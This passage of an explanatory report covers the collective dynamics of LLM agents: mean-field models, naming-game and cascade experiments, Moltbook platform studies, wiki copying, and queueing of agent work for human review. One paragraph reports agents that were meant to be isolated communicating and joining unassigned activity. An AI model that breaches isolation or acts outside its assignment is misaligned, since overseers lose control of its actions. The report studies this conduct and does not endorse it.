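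The group size at which the outcome becomes certain varied from 2 agents, for Llama with "short"/"tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black"/"White". Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a trial with five agents would have led to the wrong prediction for larger groups. With "old"/"young" and "less"/"more", large Llama groups often reached no agreement.

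### How mean-field theory works

Mean-field theory is a method from physics for working out the behaviour of a large group from that of one member. The steps are to measure how one agent responds to its surroundings, replace each agent's actual surroundings with their average, and find the states in which agents responding to that average would reproduce it.

Suppose a company has 1,000 coding agents that can write each file in an old style or a new one. Before choosing, an agent looks at recent files, a share x of which use the new style. Tests of one agent show that it picks the new style with probability

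p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(x − 0.4)))

This is the same S-shaped curve as in Itkin's model of punishment. An agent that sees 20% of files in the new style picks it 12% of the time, and one that sees 60% picks it 88% of the time. If all the agents choose again in each round, a share of x in one round becomes p(x) in the next. The table shows two groups that start five percentage points apart.

| Round | Start at 30% | Start at 35% |
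|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 38% |
| 2 | 21% | 44% |
| 3 | 13% | 61% |
| 4 | 6% | 89% |
| 5 | 3% | 99% |
| Final state | 2.2% | 99.7% |

The share stops changing where p(x) = x, which happens at about 2.2%, 33% and 99.7%. The slope of p(x) at each of these points is the loop gain. The gain is 0.22 at 2.2% and 0.03 at 99.7%, so both states are stable. At 33% it is 2.2, which makes 33% the tipping point between them.

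Committed agents fit into the same calculation. If a share c of the agents always use the new style, the rule for the next round becomes

next x = c + (1 − c) p(x)

If the group starts in the old style and 8% of its agents are committed to the new one, the new style's share rises only to about 15% and stays there. Once c exceeds about 9.2%, this low state disappears and the whole group switches to the new style. This critical mass is far below the tipping point of 33% because the committed agents' files lead some other agents to switch, and those agents' files lead more to switch. The change is slow just above the critical mass. With 10% committed agents, the new style takes 17 rounds to pass one half, compared with 5 rounds at 15%. A researcher who stopped after ten rounds would wrongly conclude that 10% was too few.

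Language models can have response curves much like this one. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, showed an agent the current opinions of everyone else in its group and asked it to choose between two options with nothing to recommend either. For most models, the probability of choosing the first option closely followed

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

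Here m is the share of agents in favour of the first option minus the share in favour of the second, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. It is also the loop gain when opinion is evenly divided. In a large group, the steady state satisfies m* = tanh(βm*). A small majority fades away if β is below 1 and grows if β is above 1, though not necessarily until everyone agrees. At β = 1.5, for example, the group settles at about 93% to 7%.

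In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents agreed in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku agents never did. For most of the models, β fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that agreement becomes very unlikely beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

Larger groups thus had more trouble agreeing in De Marzo and colleagues' study, but became more predictable in the naming game. This is probably because of what each agent sees. An agent in the naming game sees its last five interactions, whatever the size of the group. De Marzo and colleagues' agents saw a list that grew with the group, and they responded differently as it got longer.

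The naming game has a mean-field theory too, but it has to follow many shares at once. Let x_k be the share of agents whose memory is in state k. Flint and colleagues write its rate of change as

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The first term covers agents that leave state k because of a new interaction, and the second covers agents that enter it. An agent in state i meets one in state j with probability x_i x_j, and P_k(i, j) is the chance that the first agent then moves to state k. These chances come from the table of one model's responses. The solutions match the large simulations and explain why the Llama groups never agreed on "less" or "more". For that pair, both states of full agreement are unstable, so any small deviation from either grows.

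The equation assumes that any agent can meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed the same simulated agents on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 members, where each could meet only its neighbours. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won on every network. Agreement could take up to 12 times as long when each agent had only four neighbours.

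In the two exceptions, both with GPT-4o, the network changed the winner. When any two of 100,000 agents could meet, "she" beat "he" in every run, but when each agent had four fixed neighbours, "he" won every run. Sparse networks also led agents to agree on one of the Llama pairs that had failed to settle. This happened only when agents kept the same neighbours, because neighbours' memories then became similar, which an average over the whole group doesn't capture.

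### Predicting cascades among 1,000 agents

In the mean-field examples so far, every agent has the same response curve. On a social network, some agents follow two accounts and others follow a hundred. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tests whether this difference matters for an information cascade, in which agents pass on a post because others have done so.

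Their networks each had 1,000 agents, all based on Mistral 7B, a small language model. Two networks had random links, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. In the third, most agents had three to five contacts, but a few hubs had far more, up to 155. The four posts were short political statements. Two called for limiting or stopping migration, one was about defunding the police, and one read "Everybody should have the right to own a gun."

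A cascade starts with a randomly chosen fraction of agents that have already shared the post. Every agent with at least one sharing contact then receives a prompt giving the number of contacts it has and how many of them support the post, and answers yes or no. A yes counts as sharing and is permanent, while an agent that answers no is asked again whenever more of its contacts share. Baumann and Starnini ran 100 cascades for each combination of post, network and starting fraction, using 12 starting fractions in nearly every case.

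They then tested agents one at a time. For each post, they set the number of contacts, k, and the number of those that had shared it, m, and asked the model the same question 200 times. The fraction of yes answers estimates f(m, k), the chance that an agent shares the post when it sees that m of its k contacts have. The tests covered 147 values of k and took about two million queries per post.

An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time. An agent that saw 20 of 100 contacts share, the same fraction, shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The next table shows how many contacts had to share before an agent became more likely than not to share. The ranges cover the four posts.

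| Contacts | Share needed | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

As the agents had more contacts, the number they needed rose and the fraction fell, so they followed neither a fixed number nor a fixed fraction.

### From single answers to a whole cascade

An agent may face the same post several times, so its chance of having shared by the end is higher than its chance on any one occasion. Suppose it says yes with probability 0.1 when one contact has shared, 0.2 when two have and 0.3 when three have. The chance that it refuses all three times is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, so it has shared with a probability of about one half. In general, an agent that ends up with m sharing contacts has shared with probability

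F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) (1 − f(2, k)) … (1 − f(m, k))

The theory then looks for q, the probability that a contact at the end of a randomly chosen link has shared:

q = s + (1 − s) Σ_k w_k A_k(q)

Here s is the share of agents that start the cascade, and w_k is the chance that a link leads to an agent with k contacts. A_k(q) is the chance that such an agent shares if each of its other contacts has done so with probability q. It is the average of F over the numbers of sharing contacts the agent might have. The calculation starts at q = 0 and repeats until q stops changing. The final value gives the size of the cascade. This method is still mean-field theory, since it uses averages, but it keeps a separate response for each number of contacts.

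Baumann and Starnini tested what happens without that distinction by averaging the curves over all the numbers of contacts in a network and giving every agent the averaged curve. In a simplified example, most agents have 10 contacts and a few have 100. If a fifth of their contacts have shared, agents with 10 contacts share with probability 0.01 and agents with 100 share with probability 0.5. A plain average of the two curves gives everyone a probability of about 0.25, which is 25 times too high for most of the network.

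On the network with hubs, the average curve also predicted that almost any starting share would set off a cascade through most of the network. In the simulations with the language model, it took a starting share of 5.6% to 14.7% to reach half the agents, depending on the post. The average counts each number of contacts once, so the curves of agents with ten or more contacts made up 94% of it, although these were only 11% of the agents. Weighting the curves by how many agents had each number of contacts reduced some of the errors but did not remove them.

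The average curve can also err in the other direction, by missing a cascade that happens. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the gun-rights post, the agent passed it on with probability 0.82, compared with at most 0.23 for the other posts. On the sparsest network, a cascade can grow from a small start only if agents often share a post after just one contact has. The gun-rights post met this condition and spread from 1.6% of the agents to about 73%. The average curve put the probability at 0.45 instead of 0.82 and did not predict this spread.

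A response curve measured in one large group predicted group behaviour no better. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the curve of an agent with 155 contacts. Every cascade took off, even from the smallest starting share, when they applied the curve to the fraction of an agent's contacts who were sharing, but hardly any spread when they applied it to the number of those contacts.

These errors disappear from the averaged curve if every agent has the same number of contacts, and they grow as contact numbers become more unequal. A correction based on the network alone can't fix them, because their size and direction depend on the post.

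With the separate curves, the theory came close to the simulated cascades for all four posts on all three networks, including the starting shares at which they tipped. But the post on defunding the police spread somewhat earlier than predicted, and on the two random networks its cascades were closer to the prediction from the average curve. One of the migration posts also spread slightly early.

The separate curves predict the group's behaviour well because they account for everything that could influence an agent's decision in this experiment. Each agent was given only the post, m and k, and kept no memory of earlier answers. A random draw with probability f(m, k) is therefore equivalent to querying the language model, so close agreement was to be expected, as Baumann and Starnini point out. The more informative result is that the prediction failed badly when a single variable was missing.

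### Does emergence make a group unpredictable?

Hammond and colleagues warned against relying on tests of single agents. Others go further and say that such tests cannot show what a group will do. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures that "cannot be reduced to individual agents". In an article for City St George's, University of London, Quadir quotes the physicist Andrea Baronchelli, a co-author of the naming-game studies, who compares AI agents to cars in a traffic jam, which nobody can understand by studying one car. Quadir adds that no amount of testing a single agent will reveal such outcomes.

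The experiments support the narrower claim that asking a new agent for its preference does not reliably predict the group's choice. For some word pairs, the agent's preference was the opposite of the group's. But Flint and colleagues were able to calculate the group outcomes from a table of one model's responses and the rule for who meets whom, even though the pattern was emergent in the sense that no agent had it as a goal. Tests of one agent may therefore predict a group's behaviour if they include how that agent responds to others.

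Chance also limits prediction, because even a perfect theory can give only the odds when luck decides the outcome, as it does in a group of ten naming-game agents. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Physics of Agents*, where they studied about 10,000 groups, most of them with 32 agents that exchanged written messages about mathematics problems or political statements for eight rounds. They fitted a formula in which an agent's next opinion depends on its own leaning and on the opinions of its friendly and unfriendly contacts.

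The formula scored 75–86% at predicting agents' next opinions, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and changes of mind count as much as unchanged opinions. A version that used the average opinion of the whole group instead of the opinions of each agent's contacts scored 54–74%. Given the agents' first opinions, the formula also predicted how often groups would end in each of five ways, such as keeping or reversing their majority, to within about three to five percentage points. But when El and colleagues ran the same group on the same question four times, the runs often ended differently. They also based the formula on agents that were already interacting, so its results are weaker evidence that isolated tests can predict a group's behaviour.

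Baumann and Starnini succeeded under much more favourable conditions. They used one small model, one prompt and four posts. Their agents had no memory, answered only yes or no and could not withdraw a post. The theory is less accurate when networks have many closed circles of mutual contacts, and their artificial networks had few. Agents in real use read each other's text, know who wrote it and remember earlier exchanges, and any of these could change how they respond.

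Prediction can still work when agents have memory, as it did for the naming-game agents, but the number of situations to test grows very quickly with the number of words. With five remembered interactions, two words give 1,365 possible memories and ten words give about ten billion. With free text, the number has no practical limit, so an operator has to guess which features of a situation matter and test only those.

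Baumann and Starnini suggest checking such guesses by adding one feature at a time until the predicted behaviour of a group matches a simulation of it. For the invented software team, an engineer could show a coding agent repositories in which 10%, 30% or 50% of the files contain an awkward habit, and measure how often it copies the habit. The engineer could then run a small group of agents and compare how fast the habit spreads with what those measurements predict. If it spreads faster, the agents are responding to something the tests left out, such as the age of the files or the comments in them.

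## What has been observed in large populations of agents online?

In the naming game and the cascade experiments, researchers wrote the prompts and decided which agents met. On the open internet, thousands of people set up agents for their own purposes, and observers see only what the agents publish. The largest public record of these agents comes from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents that opened in late January 2026.

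### How an agent takes part in Moltbook

Moltbook works like the discussion site Reddit. An agent writes a post in a submolt, a community with its own topic. Other agents can vote the post up or down, comment on it, or reply to earlier comments. The feed can rank posts by votes, and agents can follow one another.

The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that a person installs on a computer and connects to a language model. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw's scheduler, called the heartbeat, wakes an agent at set intervals and gives it a checklist. For an agent that has joined Moltbook, one item is to fetch a file of instructions from Moltbook's server and follow it. The agent checks the feed, may comment or write a post, and then stops until the next heartbeat.

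The feed creates a reinforcing loop in which early votes move a post up, so more agents see it, comment on it and vote for it. In the platform's first 40 days, a post's upvotes had a correlation of 0.32 with its number of comments and 0.06 with its length.

Another feedback loop could form when agents read the replies to their posts and respond. At first this hardly ever happened, because the instruction file did not include checking for replies until about 1 March. In 91% of threads with comments, the post's author never commented. Owners can also create a loop, since a person who sees a post do well can tell their agent to write more like it.

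### Eight months of activity

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers 4,189,979 posts and 19,617,496 comments by 184,909 active agents in 33,324 submolts, collected for the period from 27 January to 6 October 2026. The number of agents active each week peaked early at about 124,000, then fell by more than a factor of ten.

The table compares several patterns with those that earlier studies found among people.

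| Pattern | Exponent on Moltbook | Exponent among people |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per post (tail) | 2.22 | 1.7–1.9 (Reddit) |
| Subscribers per community (tail) | 2.40 | 1.86 (Reddit) |
| Direct replies as a discussion grows | 1.03 | about 1 (Reddit) |
| Upvotes as a discussion grows | 0.79 | about 1 (Reddit) |
| Growth in comments as a post ages | −1.23 | about −1 (Twitter) |

Attention is very unequal on both Moltbook and Reddit. Among Moltbook's most discussed posts, posts become about 2.3 times rarer with each doubling in the number of comments, compared with 1.6–1.9 times on Reddit. These ratios assume that comment counts follow a power law, but a pure power law is not the best fit to Moltbook's full eight months of data.

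Reddit and Moltbook differ most clearly in upvotes. A discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook. De Marzo and colleagues found that none of downvotes, the author's standing, contentious topics or late comments accounted for this. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that the early checklist included commenting but not voting. That may explain why agents vote so little, but a general reluctance to vote would lower upvotes by the same factor in small and large discussions, so upvotes would still grow in proportion to comments.

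Even when agents' behaviour closely matches that of humans, the cause can be different. On Moltbook, as on Reddit and Twitter, deeper discussions tend to be narrower for their size. A standard random-branching model also produces this pattern, but its threads grow deeper and wider at the same rate. Moltbook's threads grow almost entirely in width, so a thread with ten times as many comments is only about a quarter deeper.

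These results exclude 33,578 posts that spam accounts had flooded. These posts made up 0.8% of all posts but held about half of the stored comments. The findings on the shape and timing of discussions also exclude posts with 100 or more comments, which held about 62% of all comments.

### A network that depends on a few agents

The same inequality appears in who comments on whom. In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) linked two agents if one had commented on the other's post. Their network of about 40,000 agents had a densely connected core of 343, or 0.9%. They then removed agents and measured how much of the largest connected group remained.

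| Agents removed | Chosen at random | Those with comments from the most agents | Those who commented on the most agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

Removing the agents that comment most widely breaks the network apart, while removing agents at random does little damage beyond the loss of those agents. A fault or takeover affecting a few hundred of the most widely commenting accounts could therefore do far more damage than the same number of random failures.

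Spam may account for part of this fragility. One account in the data wrote 120,969 comments, while the median account wrote one. An agent whose only contact was a spam comment drops out of the network when the spammer does, but it loses nothing useful.

Sodano and colleagues also conclude that information can spread through the whole network, because 99.9% of the agents belong to one connected group. That figure ignores the direction of the comments. When direction is taken into account, only 33.5% of the agents belong to the largest group in which every member can reach every other. A comment also isn't evidence that either agent affected what the other did next.

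### Do the agents influence one another?

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, conclude that agents respond strongly to social reward. They followed 148,335 agents for a month and found each one's most upvoted post. Agents with the highest karma, a running total of approval, wrote about 60% of their posts after that one, compared with about 35% for agents with middling karma. Of 9,214 agents with a usable self-description, 71% wrote posts that resembled it less after their most upvoted post than before.

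Chance could produce some of this pattern. If an agent's best post falls at a random place among its n posts, the average share of its posts that come later is (n − 1)/(2n). This is 33% for an agent with three posts and approaches 50% for one with many, so the difference between the groups may partly reflect how much they post. The 60% is higher than chance alone would give, but the platform was busiest at its launch, so an early post had a larger audience and left more time for later posts. The change in content also has another possible explanation, because Feng and colleagues found that agents moved away from their self-descriptions during their first week anyway.

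In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the 30% with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest, and measured whether the agent's next ten posts moved toward the high-scoring ones. To compare the result with chance, they shuffled the scores and repeated the calculation. The real and shuffled results were nearly the same, and both centred on zero.

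The study also compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on another agent's post. The later posts were no closer in meaning to that post than the earlier ones, and a comparison with random posts from the same day gave much the same result. The most influential agents changed from day to day, so no lasting leaders appeared.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 3.3% of the links between agents were mutual, compared with 22% on Twitter. They also used a program trained on human arguments, which detected no argumentative connection between a comment and what it replied to in 65% of cases. This measure may understate how often agents respond to each other, because a greeting or a question can be a real response without supporting or opposing anything.

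The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. An agent could post more often after a success without changing what it writes about. Feng and colleagues would detect that change, but Li and colleagues would not. The shuffled-score test also needs at least 20 posts per agent, while the average agent in Feng and colleagues' data wrote seven. The test therefore covers only the most prolific agents, many of which may run on fixed scripts.

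Influence can also be brief. Feng and colleagues found that 13.7% of the comments under hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. An agent may pick up the tone of the text it is replying to without carrying it into its next post. The evidence for a lasting effect on agents is weak, and the better-controlled tests found almost no lasting effect.

Feng and colleagues also report shared norms. They grouped similar posts within each of 189 submolts, and a language model judged that 130 of the submolts had at least one clear recurring pattern. Agents also complained when automated token-trading posts flooded their communities. But the agents may not have learned these patterns from one another, because copies of one model with similar instructions may write alike from the start.

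### Instructions that reach every agent at once

Researchers can use Moltbook's instruction files to see how much behaviour a common cause can explain. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the files to date six changes to them, and compared activity before and after each one. A comment limit introduced on 31 January had no visible effect. The table shows the other five changes.

| Date | Change | Measure | Before | After |
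|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Agents check in every 30 minutes instead of every 4 hours | Posts that receive a comment | 90% | 32% |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the general submolt | Cryptocurrency posts there per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
| 25 February | A puzzle before posts appear, and looser rules on following | Posts per day | 12,176 | 31,629 |
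| About 1 March | New checklist, with advice not to post merely because time has passed | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits work and that agents ignore advice until it becomes an explicit step in the checklist. The first-day limits fit this conclusion well, but the March change fits it less well because the wording they credit with halving the number of posts was itself advice. The new checklist also included an instruction for agents to upvote what they enjoyed, yet the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

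Every agent received each change at about the same time, so there was no unchanged group for comparison. Other events also overlapped with the changes. For example, comments surged to 2.2 million in a single day during the week before the first-day limits, so some of the later fall might have happened without the limits.

Even so, several of the shifts are large and sudden. One edited file can apparently change the behaviour of thousands of agents in the same way on the same day, without any agent affecting another. An observer who saw only the posts could mistake this for a habit spreading from agent to agent.

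### Which agents act on their own?

During its first week, Moltbook became famous for agents that discussed their consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and wrote manifestos against humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) asks how much of this came from people. An agent that acts only on its scheduled heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, but the intervals become irregular when a person tells it to post right away. Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the time between each account's posts, which is low when the posts are evenly spaced.

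| Coefficient of variation | Li's classification | Share of authors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

The shares cover the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, out of 55,932 in the platform's first two weeks. None of the six viral themes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account. The religion, cryptocurrency promotion and talk of consciousness all started with accounts that posted irregularly. The phrase "my human" came from the platform's suggestions.

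A security breach allowed a partial check, because Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Hostile posts about humanity fell from 0.43% of all posts before the breach to 0.06% afterwards. The early return of irregular accounts suggests that their owners were more attentive, but an owner who reconnects an agent quickly has not necessarily written its posts. Li also attributes a later rise in regular posting to heartbeat agents not needing reconnection, which contradicts the account that every agent had to be reconnected by hand.

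Timing is an imperfect sign of who is in control. Suppose an agent decides at random, with probability p, whether to post at each heartbeat. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − p), so the agent counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than three quarters of its heartbeats. An agent that posts on a quarter of them has a coefficient of 0.87 and counts as unclear, even though nobody is directing it.

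The outage could also distort the scores if the calculation includes it. Nineteen intervals of four hours and one of 44 hours give a coefficient of about 1.45, which would move a perfectly regular agent into the human-influenced group.

Zerhoudi and colleagues drew almost the opposite conclusion from irregular timing. Of the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of their study, 99 were irregular, and many acted in bursts with less than a second between actions. Zerhoudi and colleagues took these bursts as a sign of automated scripts, since no person can type that fast. Li's percentages are therefore not a reliable count of human and autonomous authors, though they do give reason to doubt that everything on Moltbook is the agents' own work.

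### Evidence that interaction caused a pattern

To show that a behaviour is emergent, researchers need to compare it with what the agents would have done without interacting. Nobody can rerun Moltbook with the agents disconnected, but researchers can use shuffled scores and random posts from the same day for comparison. They also need evidence that people did not direct the behaviour, such as records of the instructions that owners gave. Finally, they need to rule out shared training and shared instructions as the cause. One test is to give the same models the same instructions without the other agents' posts and see whether the pattern still appears.

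In June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began leaving notes for one another on a small public wiki, although nobody had asked them to cooperate. In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, agents that were meant to be isolated began to communicate, and about 700 of some 1,200 joined an activity nobody had assigned (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

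The wiki is particularly useful for tracing influence because its records show what was visible before each edit. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied 1,201 usernames there, after removing accounts flagged as human. New arrivals chose pages roughly in proportion to each page's share of the list of recent edits, so a page that filled a fifth of the list attracted about a fifth of the choices. The number of agents that had already written on a page mattered much less.

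In a simulation, agents either started a page or picked one at random from the last 100 edits. This simple rule was enough to produce very unequal attention, with 2.8% of pages attracting at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1% on the real wiki. Heavy-tailed distributions of attention like those on Moltbook can therefore arise without any agent judging which pages are better.

De Marzo and colleagues used wording to separate copying from training. They chose 17 pairs of competing forms, such as two names for a round of the test or numbers with and without a comma. If a share ρ of the uses on a page has form A, the next agent writes A with probability

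P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) ρ

Here μ_A is the chance that an agent writes form A when the page shows only form B, and μ_B is the reverse. De Marzo and colleagues interpret these two floors as the model's own habits. Together they averaged 0.09 for names coined on the wiki, 0.23 for near-synonyms and 0.28 for habits such as capitalisation. One would expect the lowest floors for coined names if agents had to see those names before using them.

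The factor in front of ρ acts as the loop gain for copying, and for near-synonyms it is 0.77. If 80% of the uses on a page have form A and the two floors are equal, the next agent writes A about 73% of the time. The page's majority therefore tends to shrink slowly instead of growing. But most pages were active for only about an hour, which was probably too short for early wording to fade. The wiki's pages ended up fairly consistent internally but different from one another.

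The evidence for copying is still incomplete. Agents on the same page were often working on the same task, so the task's wording may have led them to write alike. The logs also don't record what the agents read. But when the form favoured on the page differed from the one favoured in the wiki's latest uses, agents followed the page 72% of the time. A habit shared by all the agents would be a poor explanation for that.

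## What happens when agents' work must wait for human review?

On Moltbook and the wiki, agents could publish without anyone's approval. In the invented software team, a change goes into the product only after one of the two reviewers approves it. The coding agents can finish changes at any hour, but the reviewers work limited hours, so finished changes wait in a queue.

Two numbers determine how busy the reviewers are. The arrival rate, λ, is the average number of changes that arrive in a given period, and the service time, S, is how long it takes to review one. Together they give the utilisation, ρ, the average share of review capacity that incoming work requires. Suppose the two reviewers have a combined eight hours a day for review, and twelve changes arrive each day, each taking half an hour to review. The work takes six of the eight hours, so utilisation is 75%.

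Little's law connects the size of a queue with the time that work spends in it:

L = λW

Little's law is L = λW, where L is the average number of changes in the review queue, λ is the average number that arrive per day, and W is the average number of days a change spends in the queue. If 12 changes arrive a day and 36 are open on average, a change takes three days on average. The law holds whatever order the reviewers work in and however much the changes differ, as long as the averages settle down over time. An operator can therefore work out the average time from two counts, without timing individual changes.

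### Why waits grow before capacity runs out

Changes can wait for review even when reviewers have enough time for all of them, because changes arrive irregularly. If one arrived exactly every 40 minutes and each review took exactly 30 minutes, none would ever wait. But reviewers cannot use a quiet hour to get ahead on changes that haven't arrived yet, and a rush of changes leaves a backlog that lasts until they clear it. The closer utilisation is to 100%, the less spare time they have to do so.

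The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the average wait before review begins:

W_q = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × E[S]

- ρ/(1 − ρ) is the congestion factor, the ratio of busy time to spare time.
- (1 + c²)/2 is the variability factor. c² is the squared coefficient of variation of the service times, or their variance divided by the square of their mean.
- E[S] is the average service time.

The formula treats the reviewers as a single server and assumes that changes arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate. The table applies it to half-hour reviews with c² = 1, which makes the variability factor 1.

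| Utilisation | Congestion factor | Average wait in working hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 4.5 |
| 95% | 19 | 9.5 |
| 99% | 99 | 49.5 |

Raising reviewers' workload from 90% to 95% of their capacity adds about 6% more work but more than doubles the wait. At 100%, the formula gives no finite wait.

The formula follows from what a new arrival finds. It has to wait for the reviewers to finish their current job and then for every change already in line. By Little's law, there are λW_q changes in line on average, and clearing them takes λW_q × E[S], or ρW_q. The remainder of the current job averages λE[S²]/2, where E[S²] is the average of the squared service times. Adding the two gives

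W_q = λE[S²]/2 + ρW_q

and solving for W_q gives the formula.

The square appears because a longer job delays each change that arrives during it by more, and more changes arrive during it. Suppose nine changes in ten take half an hour to review and the tenth takes five and a half hours. The average is one hour, but the long jobs fill 55% of the reviewers' busy time, so a change that arrives when they are busy will more often than not arrive during a long job. The average wait is 3.25 times what it would be if every change took exactly an hour.

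When two reviewers share a queue, one can keep it moving while the other is stuck on a long job. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) checks a simulated two-reviewer queue against a multi-reviewer version of the formula, and the simulated waits show the same steep growth as utilisation rises. For the kind of work in the table, if two reviewers each take an hour over a change, the next change waits about 1.8 hours at 80% utilisation and 4.3 hours at 90%.

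### When faster work means longer waits

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply the formula to a team that can either do a task itself or check an AI system's draft of it. Checking takes less time than doing the task, but some errors escape review and return as rework. The human time that an AI-assisted task takes is

T = r + M × R

where r is the review time and R is the time spent on rework. M is 1 if an escaped error comes back and 0 if none does.

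In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, a task takes an hour on average by hand, with little variation (the squared coefficient of variation, c², is 0.10). Reviewing an AI draft takes half an hour, but in 15% of cases an error escapes and later takes about 2 hours and 20 minutes to fix, which brings the average to 0.85 hours. Most assisted tasks take 30 minutes, but a few take nearly three hours. As a result, c² rises to 1.25, more than twelve times its value for manual work, even though the average time falls by 15%. Bartolucci and Vivo chose these numbers for illustration and did not measure them in a real team.

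The next table breaks the wait into its three factors. Capacity is one hour of human attention per hour, and times are in hours.

| Tasks per hour | Route | Utilisation | Congestion | Variability | Mean time | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Manual | 60% | 1.50 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | AI-assisted | 51% | 1.04 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | Manual | 90% | 9.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 4.95 |
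| 0.9 | AI-assisted | 77% | 3.26 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 3.11 |

AI assistance roughly doubles the variability factor at any arrival rate, but the time it saves reduces congestion more when tasks arrive faster. At 0.6 tasks per hour, the manual team has plenty of spare time, and the saving cuts congestion by less than a third, which doesn't make up for the extra variability. At 0.9, the manual team has only a tenth of its time to spare. The same saving more than doubles that spare time and cuts congestion by almost two thirds, which outweighs the extra variability. Waits are equal with and without AI assistance at about 0.76 tasks per hour.

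Bartolucci and Vivo call this divergence between average task time and waiting time the variance wedge. They also derive how much variability a team can tolerate. AI assistance shortens the wait only if its c² is below

(1/s²) × (1 − ρ_H s)/(1 − ρ_H) × (1 + c_H²) − 1

where s is the assisted mean time divided by the manual mean time, ρ_H is the manual team's utilisation, and c_H² is the squared coefficient of variation of manual work. In the example, the limit is 0.87 at 0.6 tasks per hour and 2.58 at 0.9. The actual value of 1.25 lies between them.

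If all tasks are alike, the wait is shortest when every task takes whichever of the two routes is better at the given arrival rate, because sending more tasks that way always shortens the wait. A real team might still do best using both routes, because it can give the AI the routine tasks and keep the unusual ones for itself.

The wedge has only a small effect in this example. The wait excludes the time people spend on the task itself, which is shorter with AI assistance. When that time is included, at 0.6 tasks per hour a task takes about 1.85 hours with assistance and 1.83 without, a difference of just over a minute. The assisted route is slower overall only between about 0.48 and 0.67 tasks per hour. Rarer but longer rework would widen the gap, so the main practical lesson is to measure the spread of task times as well as the average.

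The comparison also holds the arrival rate fixed, although agents usually increase it. Suppose a team receives 0.6 tasks per hour when working manually and 0.9 after adopting AI. Its average wait rises from 0.83 to 3.11 hours, even though AI assistance is the better choice at the new rate. A 15% saving in time per task offsets an increase in arrivals of about 18%, and a larger increase leaves the team busier than before.

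### An overloaded team

At 1.1 tasks per hour, the manual team has 10% more work than it can do. Its backlog grows by about four hours of work in every 40-hour week. The wait grows too, so it has no long-run average. The first thing to check for an overloaded team is whether its queue can be stable.

Let x be the share of tasks that take the AI route, τ_H the average human time for a manual task and τ_A the average for an assisted one. The average task then takes (1 − x)τ_H + xτ_A. The queue is stable only if arrivals multiplied by this average are less than the capacity C:

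λ[(1 − x)τ_H + xτ_A] < C

If assisted tasks take less time than manual ones, solving for x gives

x > (λτ_H − C) / (λ(τ_H − τ_A))

At 1.1 tasks per hour, the right-hand side is 0.1 / (1.1 × 0.15), or about 61%. A team that sends exactly that share to the AI is still at full utilisation, so it needs to send more. The average wait is about 52 hours when 70% of tasks go to the AI, 26 hours at 80% and 14 hours at 100%.

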